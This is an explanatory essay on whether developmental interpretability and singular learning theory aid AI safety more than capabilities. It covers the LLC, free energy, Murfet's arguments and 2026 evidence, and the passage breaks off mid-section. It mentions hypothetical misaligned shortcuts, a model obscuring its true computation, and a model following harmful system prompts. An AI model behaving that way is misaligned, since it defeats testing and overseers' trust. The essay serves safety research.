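# Does developmental interpretability help AI safety more than AI capabilities? The advocates' case and the evidence

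## What developmental interpretability measures, and what a differential safety benefit would be

Developmental interpretability researchers study how internal structure forms in a neural network during training. Their field is a branch of interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a network's outputs. Most interpretability researchers analyze a finished network, but those in this branch follow the network through training and look for the points at which new structure appears. They use mathematics from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators over about two decades. The research group Timaeus has led the effort, and its members have argued that the work does more to make AI safe than to make AI powerful.

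### Training, loss and singular models

A neural network uses its weights (also called parameters) to turn inputs into outputs. Weights are adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the network predicts its data. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Training lowers the loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and changes each weight slightly to lower the loss on that batch. If every possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there, training is a walk downhill. Researchers call this terrain the loss landscape.

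Classical statistics has a good theory of such landscapes for models called regular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different weights always produce different predictions and any tiny change in the weights changes the predictions at a nonzero rate (formally, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere). Fitting a straight line to points meets both conditions, since the line moves whenever its slope or intercept changes. A model that fails either condition is called singular.

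Different weights can make a neural network compute the same function. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive signals through unchanged and blocks negative ones. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who brought singular learning theory (SLT) to AI alignment, told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that such symmetries are the boring part because they exist everywhere in the landscape. SLT focuses on degeneracy, the freedom to move the weights without increasing the loss, where it varies from place to place. One solution to a task may allow such movement in two directions and another in ten, because the two solutions model the data in qualitatively different ways.

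### The local learning coefficient

The central quantity of the field, the local learning coefficient (LLC), puts a number on degeneracy. Take a trained network whose weights w* sit at the bottom of a valley. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it follows a power law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

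Here c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (At some points of the landscape an extra logarithmic factor appears, which does not affect λ.)

An example with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε fill a disk of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value without changing the loss, and these settings fill a strip of width 2√ε and fixed length. The area now grows as the square root of ε, so λ = 1/2. Halving ε removes half of the disk's area but only about 29 percent of the strip's. Lau and colleagues also describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when one halves an already small error, which is one bit for the disk and half a bit for the strip.

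Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically therefore adds one half to the LLC. A regular model with d weights has an LLC of d/2 at every minimum, so the LLC cannot distinguish between its minima. In singular models the LLC varies, and it depends on more than the number of free directions. For the loss x²y⁴, the LLC at the origin is 1/4, although neither weight is free to move across the whole neighborhood.

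A solution with a low LLC thus has plenty of slack, and researchers interpret it as simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the LLC as a measure of "effective local complexity". But this sense of "simple" can differ from the ordinary one. Lau and colleagues constructed a one-weight model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the identity function an LLC of 1/2, so the lookup table is simpler by this measure. The LLC measures how easily a particular architecture can represent a solution. It is an open question whether this corresponds, in real networks, to simplicity in any more general sense.

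Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a landscape with millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines a downhill push from the loss, a spring-like pull back toward w*, and random noise; the name of the procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They record the loss along the way and compute

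λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

where n is the number of training examples. If jostling the weights barely raises the loss, the valley is roomy and the estimate is low. The formula gives the right answer in the two-weight example: with a loss of x² + y² the sampled weights have an average excess loss of 1/(nβ), so the estimate is 1, and with x² alone it is 1/2. Each sample costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.

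Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact coefficients for that case. The estimates agreed with theory in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For ordinary networks, no exact values are available to check against. Murfet told Filan that the absolute values for language models are most likely wrong, and that changes in the estimate over training are more trustworthy than the values themselves. Others have looked for similar measurements that need less computation. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a related local volume that needs only a small number of samples and can be based on changes in a network's outputs instead of its loss.

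One early use of the estimator bears on the dispute over capabilities. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. In most runs the training loss fell to zero, so it couldn't be used to compare them. The LLC, which is meant to describe internal structure, still differed between runs, and the settings that produced a lower LLC also produced higher accuracy on unseen images.

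### Free energy and the senses of "phase transition"

SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning, which differs from SGD. A Bayesian learner does not walk through the landscape. It holds a probability for every setting of the weights and revises all of them as data arrive; the revised distribution is the posterior. How much posterior probability lies near a given solution depends on a quantity called the free energy:

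F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the solution's loss, λ is its LLC and n is the number of examples. A solution with lower free energy is more probable, and the odds of one solution over another are the exponential of the difference in their free energies.

Suppose first that two solutions have the same loss. Wang and Murfet (2026) study such a case in *Patterning*. A network can classify strings of brackets by checking how they nest or by counting whether openings equal closings, and on suitable training data both methods are perfect. Suppose one solution has an LLC of 10 and the other an LLC of 11 (invented figures). The terms in L cancel, so the free energies differ by log n. With 1,000 examples that difference is 6.9, and the simpler solution is favored by about 1,000 to 1. With a million examples the odds are about a million to one.

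When the losses differ, accuracy and simplicity compete, and the amount of data decides between them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out a case with exact numbers. Their network must squeeze six features through a two-dimensional bottleneck and then reconstruct them. It represents features as arrows in a plane. In one solution five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth feature goes unrepresented (λ = 7, L = 0.06874). In another, all six arrows form a hexagon (λ = 8.5, L = 0.04819). The hexagon fixes three weights that the pentagon leaves free, hence the extra 3/2. Putting these values into the formula gives:

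| Examples (n) | Pentagon: nL + λ log n | Hexagon: nL + λ log n | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 27.5 + 41.9 = 69.4 | 19.3 + 50.9 = 70.2 | Pentagon |
| 1,000 | 68.7 + 48.4 = 117.1 | 48.2 + 58.7 = 106.9 | Hexagon |

The short formula omits lower-order terms, so it gives only an approximate crossing point. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch near 600 examples and observed it between 600 and 700 when they sampled the posterior.

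That switch is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense, meaning that at some critical amount of data, most of the probability jumps from one kind of solution to another. One compares the posterior for 400 examples with the posterior for 1,000, which involves no training run.

A dynamical phase transition, by contrast, happens within a single training run. The weights stay near one critical point, where the loss surface is level, and then move to another. On a plot of the loss, this often looks like a plateau, a drop and a second plateau. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC rose in a step each time.

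Many people use "phase transition" even more loosely, for any S-shaped bend in a loss curve, whatever its cause. A commenter on Timaeus's founding announcement gave the example of induction heads. These are attention heads, components that draw on earlier parts of the text, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token before. The commenter wrote that their formation can bend the loss curve but probably has nothing to do with a change in the minima of anything like an energy. The respondent distinguished the Bayesian sense of the term from the dynamical one, and conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks larger than toy models.

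Chen and colleagues write that Bayesian and dynamical transitions have no necessary relation, and the Bayesian transition they found from a pentagon to a hexagon never appeared in their SGD runs. They proposed a weaker link, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which every dynamical transition in a training run has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. The link matters because every theorem in SLT concerns the posterior, while every commercial model is trained with some form of gradient descent. Wang and Murfet still describe the correspondence as a hypothesis.

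A smooth loss curve does not rule out sudden changes in a network's structure, because a large network learns many things at once and steady progress on some can hide a sudden change in another. As Murfet put it to Filan, a network may be steadily memorizing the names of US presidents while some unrelated structure appears elsewhere in its weights. For this reason, researchers often speak of developmental stages, which are periods of training when a particular structure forms. They mark off these stages by changes in measured quantities such as the LLC. Identifying a stage is a weaker claim than saying that a phase transition took place, and most of the evidence from language models is about stages.

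### Susceptibility

The LLC yields one number for a whole network or, with all other weights frozen, one number for a single part of it. It does not tell an observer which data the part responds to. For that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

Here φ is a measured property of some component, typically how far the loss rises when only that component's weights vary. ΔL is the change in loss when the training data shifts slightly, for instance when more computer code is mixed into general text. The covariance is over weight settings sampled near the trained ones. A susceptibility is therefore how much a property of part of a network responds to a small change in the training data.

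Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as the rate at which the average of φ changes as the shift in the data grows, divided by the constant nβ. Shifting the data by a small amount h multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−nβhΔL), up to normalization, so settings that do well on the added data become more likely. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to h gives −nβ times the covariance of φ and ΔL, and dividing by nβ leaves minus the covariance. Researchers can therefore predict the response from samples around the existing network, without training a new one on the altered data. Physicists also use "susceptibility" for the way a material's magnetization responds to an outside magnetic field.

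Baker and colleagues also compute susceptibilities for individual tokens. A value below a component's average suggests that the component helps to predict that token in that context, and a value above it suggests that the component works against the prediction. A table of these values, with components along one side and data along the other, shows which parts of a network respond alike. Researchers can also use such a table in reverse, to choose training data that makes a particular structure form or keeps it from forming. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

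### What "differential" adds

None of these definitions mentions safety. The claim that such measurements favor safety draws on an older idea called differential technological development. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* describes this as trying to reduce the risks of new technology and capture its benefits by influencing the order in which technologies are developed. *Differential technology development*, a working paper on responsible innovation, cites the precedent of low-emission technologies, which governments advanced ahead of others because they reduce or replace a harm.

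*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applied the idea to individual research projects. It asks safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that arise as a side effect. Its example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a system was trained on. Models that are more accurate in general also tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection while leaving accuracy roughly unchanged, and those improvements are differential. *Safetywashing* (2024), which studied many safety benchmarks, warns that it is difficult to tell in advance which of them merely follow general capabilities, so researchers have to measure this.

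A body of research such as developmental interpretability has a differential safety benefit if it reduces risk from AI by more than it adds to that risk by speeding up capabilities. The added risk comes from capability spillover, in which people use safety-motivated research to make models stronger or cheaper to train.

People on both sides tend to conflate three questions: whether the work helps safety at all, whether it helps capabilities at all, and which effect is larger. Showing that it helps safety requires evidence that someone can detect or prevent a dangerous structure with these tools, and do it better than with simpler ones. Showing that it helps capabilities requires a training run that became cheaper or produced a stronger model because of the research. Neither result settles which effect is larger. An advocate who demonstrates a use for safety has shown that the safety benefit,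 S, is above zero, but the capabilities benefit, C, could still be larger. A critic who finds a use for capabilities has shown that C is above zero, which is consistent with the advocates' case as long as S is larger. Both could also be close to zero, in which case the research is harmless but has almost no differential benefit.

S and C are hard to compare because both are amounts of risk, which nobody can measure directly from a network as they can loss. Both also depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a capabilities team would have found the same trick a month later, the spillover is a month's head start. Safety benefits must be discounted in the same way. In practice, people on both sides of the debate rely on indirect evidence: general arguments about which field lacks theory most, experiments in small models, and the record of who has used the methods for what.

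### From the 2023 agenda to Resolution

Murfet and the statistician Susan Wei were among a small group in Melbourne who began asking what SLT could say about deep learning a few years before anyone tied it to AI safety. In the summer of 2023, researchers from SLT and AI alignment met in Berkeley, and on July 12 four of them published the founding agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). They proposed to detect when structural changes happen during training, locate them in particular weights, and place them in the context of the network's other structures. At best, they wrote, developers could step in to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or could abort the run. The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that they had undersold their case. He argued that a network changes slowly enough between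 transitions for an observer to see where it is heading, so the transitions are the points that matter for safety.

The agenda listed ways it could fail. Phase transitions might account for only a small fraction of the important structure. They might occur so often that nobody could sort them, or involve so much of the network that understanding each one would mean interpreting the whole network again. Or the structures that formed in them might be too isolated from one another to provide an overall understanding of the final model.

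Timaeus launched that autumn, with Jesse Hoogland as executive director, Stan van Wingerden running operations and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel running strategy. Murfet had set the research direction, and later gave up a tenured post at the University of Melbourne to lead the group's research. The group started with a $142,000 grant raised through the funding platform Manifund. In its launch announcement, it acknowledged that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability "could contribute to further acceleration in AI capabilities in the medium term", and promised institutional arrangements for handling the risk.

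In June 2026 the group and researchers from the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, formed a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Clark reported the launch in the mid-June newsletter *Import AI 461*, along with the plan to reach 40 to 80 full-time staff within about two years. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research, and Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden are on the founding team. In its launch post, Resolution placed SLT within a portfolio that also includes scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check) and game theory. It acknowledged that SLT alone might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behavior, but not what that behavior should be.

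Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. Of that, $108 million is firm, and $52 million depends on hiring and the need for computing power. The grant supports the whole portfolio, of which SLT is one part.

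## The argument that alignment needs theory and capabilities do not

Murfet's case that developmental interpretability helps safety more than capabilities is about theory in general more than any one measurement. AI developers have so far made their systems much more capable with almost no theory of deep learning. Alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act reliably as people intend, may be impossible without one. If both claims hold, alignment researchers need a good theory more than capabilities researchers do.

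### Murfet's two statements of the argument

The shorter version appears in a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, where Hoogland published an introduction to SLT in 2023. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* ended by naming the prediction of scaling laws as one of the theory's most exciting directions. (A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it.) A reader objected that this direction would mostly promote capabilities. Hoogland agreed there was a risk and called it the biggest uncertainty about the whole agenda, but thought the benefits of understanding networks currently far outweighed the benefits of improving them.

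Another comment in the thread quoted Murfet's personal views. He first cautioned that SLT was not yet a theory of deep learning and that fundamental obstacles might keep it from becoming one. He went on to say that people seemed to know enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, but did not know enough to align it, and that therefore "we have to take some risks."

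He expected theory to help alignment because some aspects of intelligence may be universal, meaning that they arise in any sufficiently intelligent system, whatever it is made of. If the aspects that matter for alignment are universal, researchers can study them now and expect their findings to hold for larger systems. Otherwise, developers have to keep getting lucky as the systems grow. This is a good reason to want a theory, but it does not by itself favor alignment over capabilities, because a universal account of how machines learn would also interest anyone trying to make them learn faster.

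Murfet gave the longer version in May 2024, when Filan asked him whether a better theory of deep learning might be as useful for causing a catastrophe as for preventing one. He answered that capabilities progress had so far required "essentially no theory", while alignment had not benefited greatly from empirical work. He thought deep learning had succeeded because it was in some sense easy, in that large networks learn well if people do relatively sensible things. He had worked in deep areas of mathematics and with physicists, and he saw nothing in deep learning's progress that demanded comparable theoretical depth.

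Murfet suspected that this success had misled people. Computer scientists who had solved one hard-looking problem with cleverness and resources might assume that they could solve alignment the same way. Filan doubted this explanation. He replied that many people who are optimistic about aligning models with ordinary training methods think the data already contains what alignment needs, and that developers only have to find a way to use it. Someone with that view can deny that alignment needs theory without making the mistake Murfet described.

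Murfet had a more specific reason for thinking alignment is a different kind of problem, which he took from a 2022 blog post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Soares had argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Developers mostly align a model by changing its training data, and some patterns in data are deeper than others. Arithmetic, for example, explains many different things a network might observe, so the network may encode it deeply. Reasoning and planning may be deep patterns too. The examples of good behavior that developers add may produce shallower structures. In situations unlike the training data, the shallow structures may break while the deep ones survive, leaving a system that is still capable but no longer aligned.

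To guard against this, someone would have to measure which structures in a network are deep and which are fragile. Murfet regards this as a question about geometry, and so within the scope of an extended SLT. But he told Filan that this was a motivating story without much support yet, and that researchers would need other quantities in addition to existing ones such as the LLC.

### What Murfet conceded

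In the LessWrong comment, Murfet explained how theory could make AI more capable. He wrote that nobody understood why transformers, the networks behind today's language models, obey scaling laws. A better understanding might let engineers raise the exponents in those laws and give smaller systems abilities such as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. He noted that some experiments already suggested that certain kinds of training data lead to in-context learning.

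A small increase in a scaling exponent can greatly reduce the computing power needed to improve a model. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−α, where C is computing power. To take two illustrative values, if α is 0.05, halving that part of the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much computing power. If α is 0.06, it takes about 100,000 times as much, or roughly a tenth of the increase needed at 0.05.

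Murfet told Filan about another way SLT could advance capabilities, which he called the main way it could do harm. Perhaps progress will stall because current models cannot easily represent some kind of reasoning that people do, and only a real insight into architecture, training or data will get past the obstacle. Someone with a good theory of how data shapes a network's structure could then use it to work backward to a better architecture.

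He also said that he had no very systematic way of weighing the trade-off, although he had discussed it with his colleagues at Timaeus and with researchers elsewhere. Part of the difficulty is that experiments yield insight roughly in proportion to the effort put into them, while a theorist may solve one problem and suddenly see the answers to many others. He warned that his assessment could look extremely foolish within six months if a new direction opened up. For the time being, Timaeus prioritized directions that seemed to have a good ratio of alignment benefit to capabilities benefit.

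Murfet's most practical concession, made in the LessWrong comment, is that theory research is probably bad in expected value if the engineering-driven approach will stall before AGI. He was milder with Filan, calling that situation "more mixed" and saying he would have to reevaluate if theory looked likely to end a stall. He said it would also count against his view if the large AI companies made real headway on the core problems of alignment by experiment. If that happened while capabilities seemed stuck, theory would have little left to add to alignment but could still do a good deal to advance capabilities.

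Murfet wanted to try unless there was a strong argument that trying was dangerous. He said it would be extremely embarrassing to face catastrophe and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years. This argument about regret depends on the premise that theory is what alignment lacks.

### Filan's four cases

Filan separated the question of whether alignment needs theory from the question of whether capabilities do. If only alignment needs theory, one should be very interested in theory. If only capabilities need it, Filan joked, one should want to "erase knowledge of linear algebra from the world". If both or neither need it, one has to think harder about how much theory would speed up each. Murfet accepted this as a nice way of putting it.

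In a simple model of the four cases, theory matters only where progress depends on it. Supplying the missing theory counts as +1 if alignment needs it and −1 if capabilities do, so the stakes are equal. If p is the chance that alignment needs theory and q is the chance that capabilities do, the expected value of the theory is p − q. The table shows this value for two illustrative sets of beliefs, treating the two questions as independent.

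| Case | Filan's advice | Value | Chance if p = 0.6, q = 0.1 | Chance if p = 0.3, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only alignment needs theory | Pursue theory | +1 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Only capabilities need theory | Suppress it (said in jest) | −1 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Both need theory | Compare the rates | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Neither needs theory | Compare the rates | 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| **Expected value** | | | **+0.5** | **−0.2** |

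Someone with the beliefs in the fourth column, which resemble Murfet's, should welcome the theory, and someone with those in the last column should not, even though SLT is the same in every column. The two questions don't need to be independent for this result to hold, because the value in each case is the sum of a benefit and a harm, and p − q is the same however the questions are related.

The assumption of equal stakes matters more. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the net effect is positive unless unblocking capabilities does more than six times as much harm as unblocking alignment does good. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the net effect is positive only if the good exceeds the harm by more than about two thirds. People who think powerful AI will probably go badly and people who think a delay would achieve little will weigh the good and the harm very differently.

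The model also assumes that SLT is the theory each side lacks, but alignment might need a different one. Suppose, again for illustration, that SLT has a 5 percent chance of supplying what alignment needs and a 30 percent chance of supplying what capabilities need. Even with Murfet-like beliefs, the benefit is then 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the harm is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the two cancel. Murfet's argument gives a reason to do theory, but an advocate of developmental interpretability also needs a reason to expect SLT to help alignment at least as readily as it helps capabilities.

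The least realistic assumption is that theory has no effect where people can progress without it. Theory can help engineers improve what they first built by trial and error, as it did with the steam engine.

### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Murfet used steam engines to explain the risk that SLT would advance capabilities. He wrote that nobody needed thermodynamics to build a steam engine, but that it helped push the technology further once engines had become too big and complex for tinkering. A train engine can be built without a working theory of thermodynamics, but a rocket probably can't. The value of SLT then depends on whether AGI is more like a train engine or a rocket.

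Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, told the same history as a story about safety. In 1817 a boiler on a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee investigated and recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. It also saw a need for longer-term research, since engines were becoming more efficient as their temperatures and pressures rose. Over the following decades physicists developed thermodynamics and a microscopic theory of gases, and scientists later learned more about how mechanical systems suddenly rupture. Hoogland compares guardrails on today's models to the safety valves, compares tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests, and says the deeper theory has yet to arrive.

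In this telling, however, the safety measures came before the theory. Iron, valves and tests were practical recommendations, and nobody had to understand thermodynamics to adopt them. The theory's early benefits are easier to see in engine performance. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of any heat engine has an upper limit. According to Asimov Press' *Limit Thinking*, he saw that the work one can get from heat depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. That explained why James Watt's engine had outperformed the older Newcomen engine, because Watt's separate condenser allowed a larger temperature difference. The inventor of the diesel engine later referred directly to Carnot's theory.

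In modern notation the limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and rejects heat at 20°C (293 kelvin) can turn at most 21 percent of the heat into work. Raise the steam to 200°C and the limit rises to 38 percent. But boiling water at 200°C has more than fifteen times the pressure it has at 100°C. An engineer who used Carnot's result to save fuel therefore had a reason to run boilers at higher pressures, where a failure does more damage. The same body of theory could help engineers design a boiler that would withstand the pressure, but nothing ensured that they would do this first.

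The inventors of steam engines also had parts of a theory to draw on, though not a finished one, which complicates the idea that tinkerers managed without theory. According to University of Houston material, Watt experimented with heat while talking to Joseph Black, a pioneer of its scientific study. Crawford (2018) concluded that almost every major innovator in steam engines corresponded directly with a physicist or mathematician who helped with the invention.

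Deep learning looks similar. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that people still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. This agrees with Murfet, but they also write that theory has begun to help practitioners, for instance in carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. They cite steam engines as a precedent for their own program, whose goals include both better performance from a fixed amount of computing power and rigorous foundations for AI safety.

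The analogy thus supports the claim that theory can eventually make a technology safer, but not that it helps safety more than performance. Supporting the stronger claim would require a difference between boilers and AI. One possible difference is that a boiler explosion leaves engineers alive to investigate it and improve the next boiler. Hoogland is concerned about long-term consequences more severe than anything seen so far. If some AI failures would be too large to learn from, understanding in advance matters more for safety with AI than it did with boilers.

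### The premises in 2026

By the test Murfet proposed, the evidence from 2026 favors the research, because capabilities have not reached a plateau. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its central estimate, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of candidate bottlenecks. If developers are reaching dangerous levels of capability without a deep theory, the lack of one cannot be what holds them back, so q in the model above is close to zero.

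There is less evidence about whether alignment needs theory. Experimental methods work fairly well on current systems in conditions that developers control. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, and that the company found individual agents rarely misbehave. Resolution's founders do not dispute that such methods work, but argue that the methods give no principled insight into when they will fail, and so are unlikely to provide confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. This more careful version of Murfet's earlier premise requires confidence in advance, which experiments alone may be unable to provide. Someone who accepts a lower standard could still think that alignment is proceeding without theory. The founders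 also acknowledge that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale, which is a reason for caution about how soon theory will supply what they think is missing.

Even if capabilities do not need theory, theory may speed them up. If a is the harm of speeding up capabilities that would have advanced anyway, on a scale where supplying alignment's missing theory is worth 1, then with q at zero the expected value of the theory is p − a. This is positive only when a is below p, so someone who puts p at 0.2 needs the harm to be much smaller than someone who puts it at 0.6 does. Theory might also speed up alignment work that could have managed without it, a benefit this formula leaves out. So even if capabilities would not plateau without theory, the harm of supplying it is small only if faster progress is not very harmful or the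 theory adds little to that progress.

How much a theory would contribute depends on how well developers do without one. Simon and colleagues describe developers as relying on trial and error. This can be read in Murfet's favor, since capabilities are advancing quickly anyway and developers may lose little if a theory never arrives. But every failed trial uses time and computing power, and a theory that helped developers decide where to look would save both. Simon and colleagues count the scaling laws that guide how developers allocate computing power as an early example of this help.

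Automated research bears on the argument even more directly. METR attributes, with some uncertainty, most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems doing AI research. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work since August 2026. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response to METR appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

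When Murfet spoke to Filan, hardly anyone could have turned SLT into a training method. He named three people, including himself, with a strong background in geometry who were working on the theory. A capabilities team would have had to learn unfamiliar mathematics, guess which result might matter, write the code and run many experiments, most of which would fail. Because so few people had the skills, there was some protection against spillover. Agents that can read mathematics and run experiments make each of these steps easier. Resolution is relying on the same progress for alignment. Its founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025, and mathematical research by frontier models, as signs that automated alignment research may now be possible.

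Agents help capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities results are easier to check. To test a new training method, an agent can train a small model and see whether the loss falls faster. No comparable measurement shows whether a model will remain aligned in situations that nobody can reproduce in a laboratory, so spillover into capabilities is easier to automate. The difficulty of checking alignment results also strengthens the case for theory in alignment, since someone has to distinguish real progress from apparent progress among many automated results. Resolution's founders hope that theory will do this, and write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Automation raises both the benefit and the harm, and the argument from 2024 gives no way to tell which rises more.

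The allocation of computing power roughly indicates who would exploit a published result first. According to Infobae, 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Of the portion that AI agents directed, 12 percent did. These figures overstate the imbalance because safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models, as Anthropic points out, and because much of the other work would have no use for SLT. They also cover only one week at one company. Still, if a theoretical result is equally useful for safety and capabilities, far more resources are available to apply it to capabilities.

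Whether those resources are applied to a result depends partly on what its discoverers publish. McCandlish explained that Anthropic removed details from METR's report partly because they might show others how to go faster. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, subject to a review for dual use, meaning potential for harm as well as benefit. Its reviewers will have to estimate what a capabilities team with thousands of agents could do with a theorem, which is harder than estimating what the few specialists of 2024 could have done with it.

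## Whether watching for danger differs from optimizing performance

Another argument that developmental interpretability helps safety more than capabilities concerns its tools. If a measurement shows when a structure forms during training, an overseer can inspect the network at that moment and perhaps keep the structure from forming. The measurement does not show how to build a better network. If watching and optimizing are separate activities, tools designed for watching should help safety more than capabilities, even if Murfet is wrong about which field needs theory.

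### The detection argument of 2023

In the founding agenda, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that knowing when and where structure changes would help evaluators and other interpretability researchers decide where to look, making safety work more efficient. They noted that in program verification, the field that tries to prove software correct, checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough to show that a program does what its authors think. For instance, a language model might compute the right answer and then obscure it, which output tests could miss. When Timaeus launched that autumn, it hoped to turn the agenda's aim of prevention into evaluation tools.

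The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 podcast interview with Hoogland and Murfet, includes an example of what such tools might catch. According to the host, Nathan Labenz, Anthropic mistakenly left a safety dataset out of Claude 4's training mix. The dataset dealt with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and without it the model followed such prompts instead of refusing. Anthropic found the fault with behavioral tests and patched it. Labenz hoped instruments could catch similar faults during training, before they seriously affected a model's behavior.

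In this case, watching structure would only have saved time, since ordinary behavioral tests found the problem anyway. Simply checking that every planned dataset had been loaded would have taken less effort than either method. The case for watching structure is stronger when those tests would miss the fault.

### Equal scores, different models

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argued that such faults should be expected. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs differently, and may then behave differently on new inputs. Standard testing therefore cannot give assurance that a widely deployed, generally intelligent system is safe.

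They used the free energy formula to show how learning could settle on the wrong solution even when the data specify the right one. Suppose a network can learn either a complex, aligned solution or a simple, misaligned shortcut that has a slightly higher loss. If one ignores lower-order terms, the Bayesian posterior favors the shortcut as long as

n / log n < (λ_aligned − λ_shortcut) / (L_shortcut − L_aligned)

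In an invented example, the LLCs differ by 10, and the shortcut fails on one example in 100, adding 1 to the loss each time. The average losses then differ by 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000, and the posterior favors the shortcut until there are about 9,100 examples. If the shortcut fails on only one example in 1,000, the posterior favors it until there are about 117,000. So the more rarely a shortcut fails, the more data it takes for the posterior to stop favoring it. The text used to train a large model from scratch contains far more examples than this, but the datasets developers use to teach good behavior can be this small.

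This is a proof of concept about Bayesian learning, and its extension to gradient descent is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues supported that hypothesis with an experiment on small transformers, which first approached a simpler solution during training and later moved to a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalized, while the complex one had memorized the training tasks. A low LLC is therefore not a warning sign in itself, and an overseer would also need to know what the structure does. An engineer could use the same measurement to stop training before the network began to memorize.

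The position paper shifted the argument from the timing of transitions to generalization, meaning how a network behaves on inputs it was not trained on. In a review of the founding agenda, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study, but thought explaining generalization was important enough to take that place. But models also need to generalize to be useful, so a better explanation of generalization would interest capabilities researchers at least as much as a list of transitions would.

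Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also set two goals, which they called learning to read and learning to write. Reading means inferring a network's internal structure from measurements. Writing means patterning, which aims to program a model's behavior more directly. Only reading is a form of watching, and a developer who could write structure into a network could use that ability for any purpose.

### The same methods with different data

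In a September 2025 talk, Hoogland said that "alignment techniques are capability techniques." He gave pairs of examples in which the training method stays the same and only the data or the source of feedback changes.

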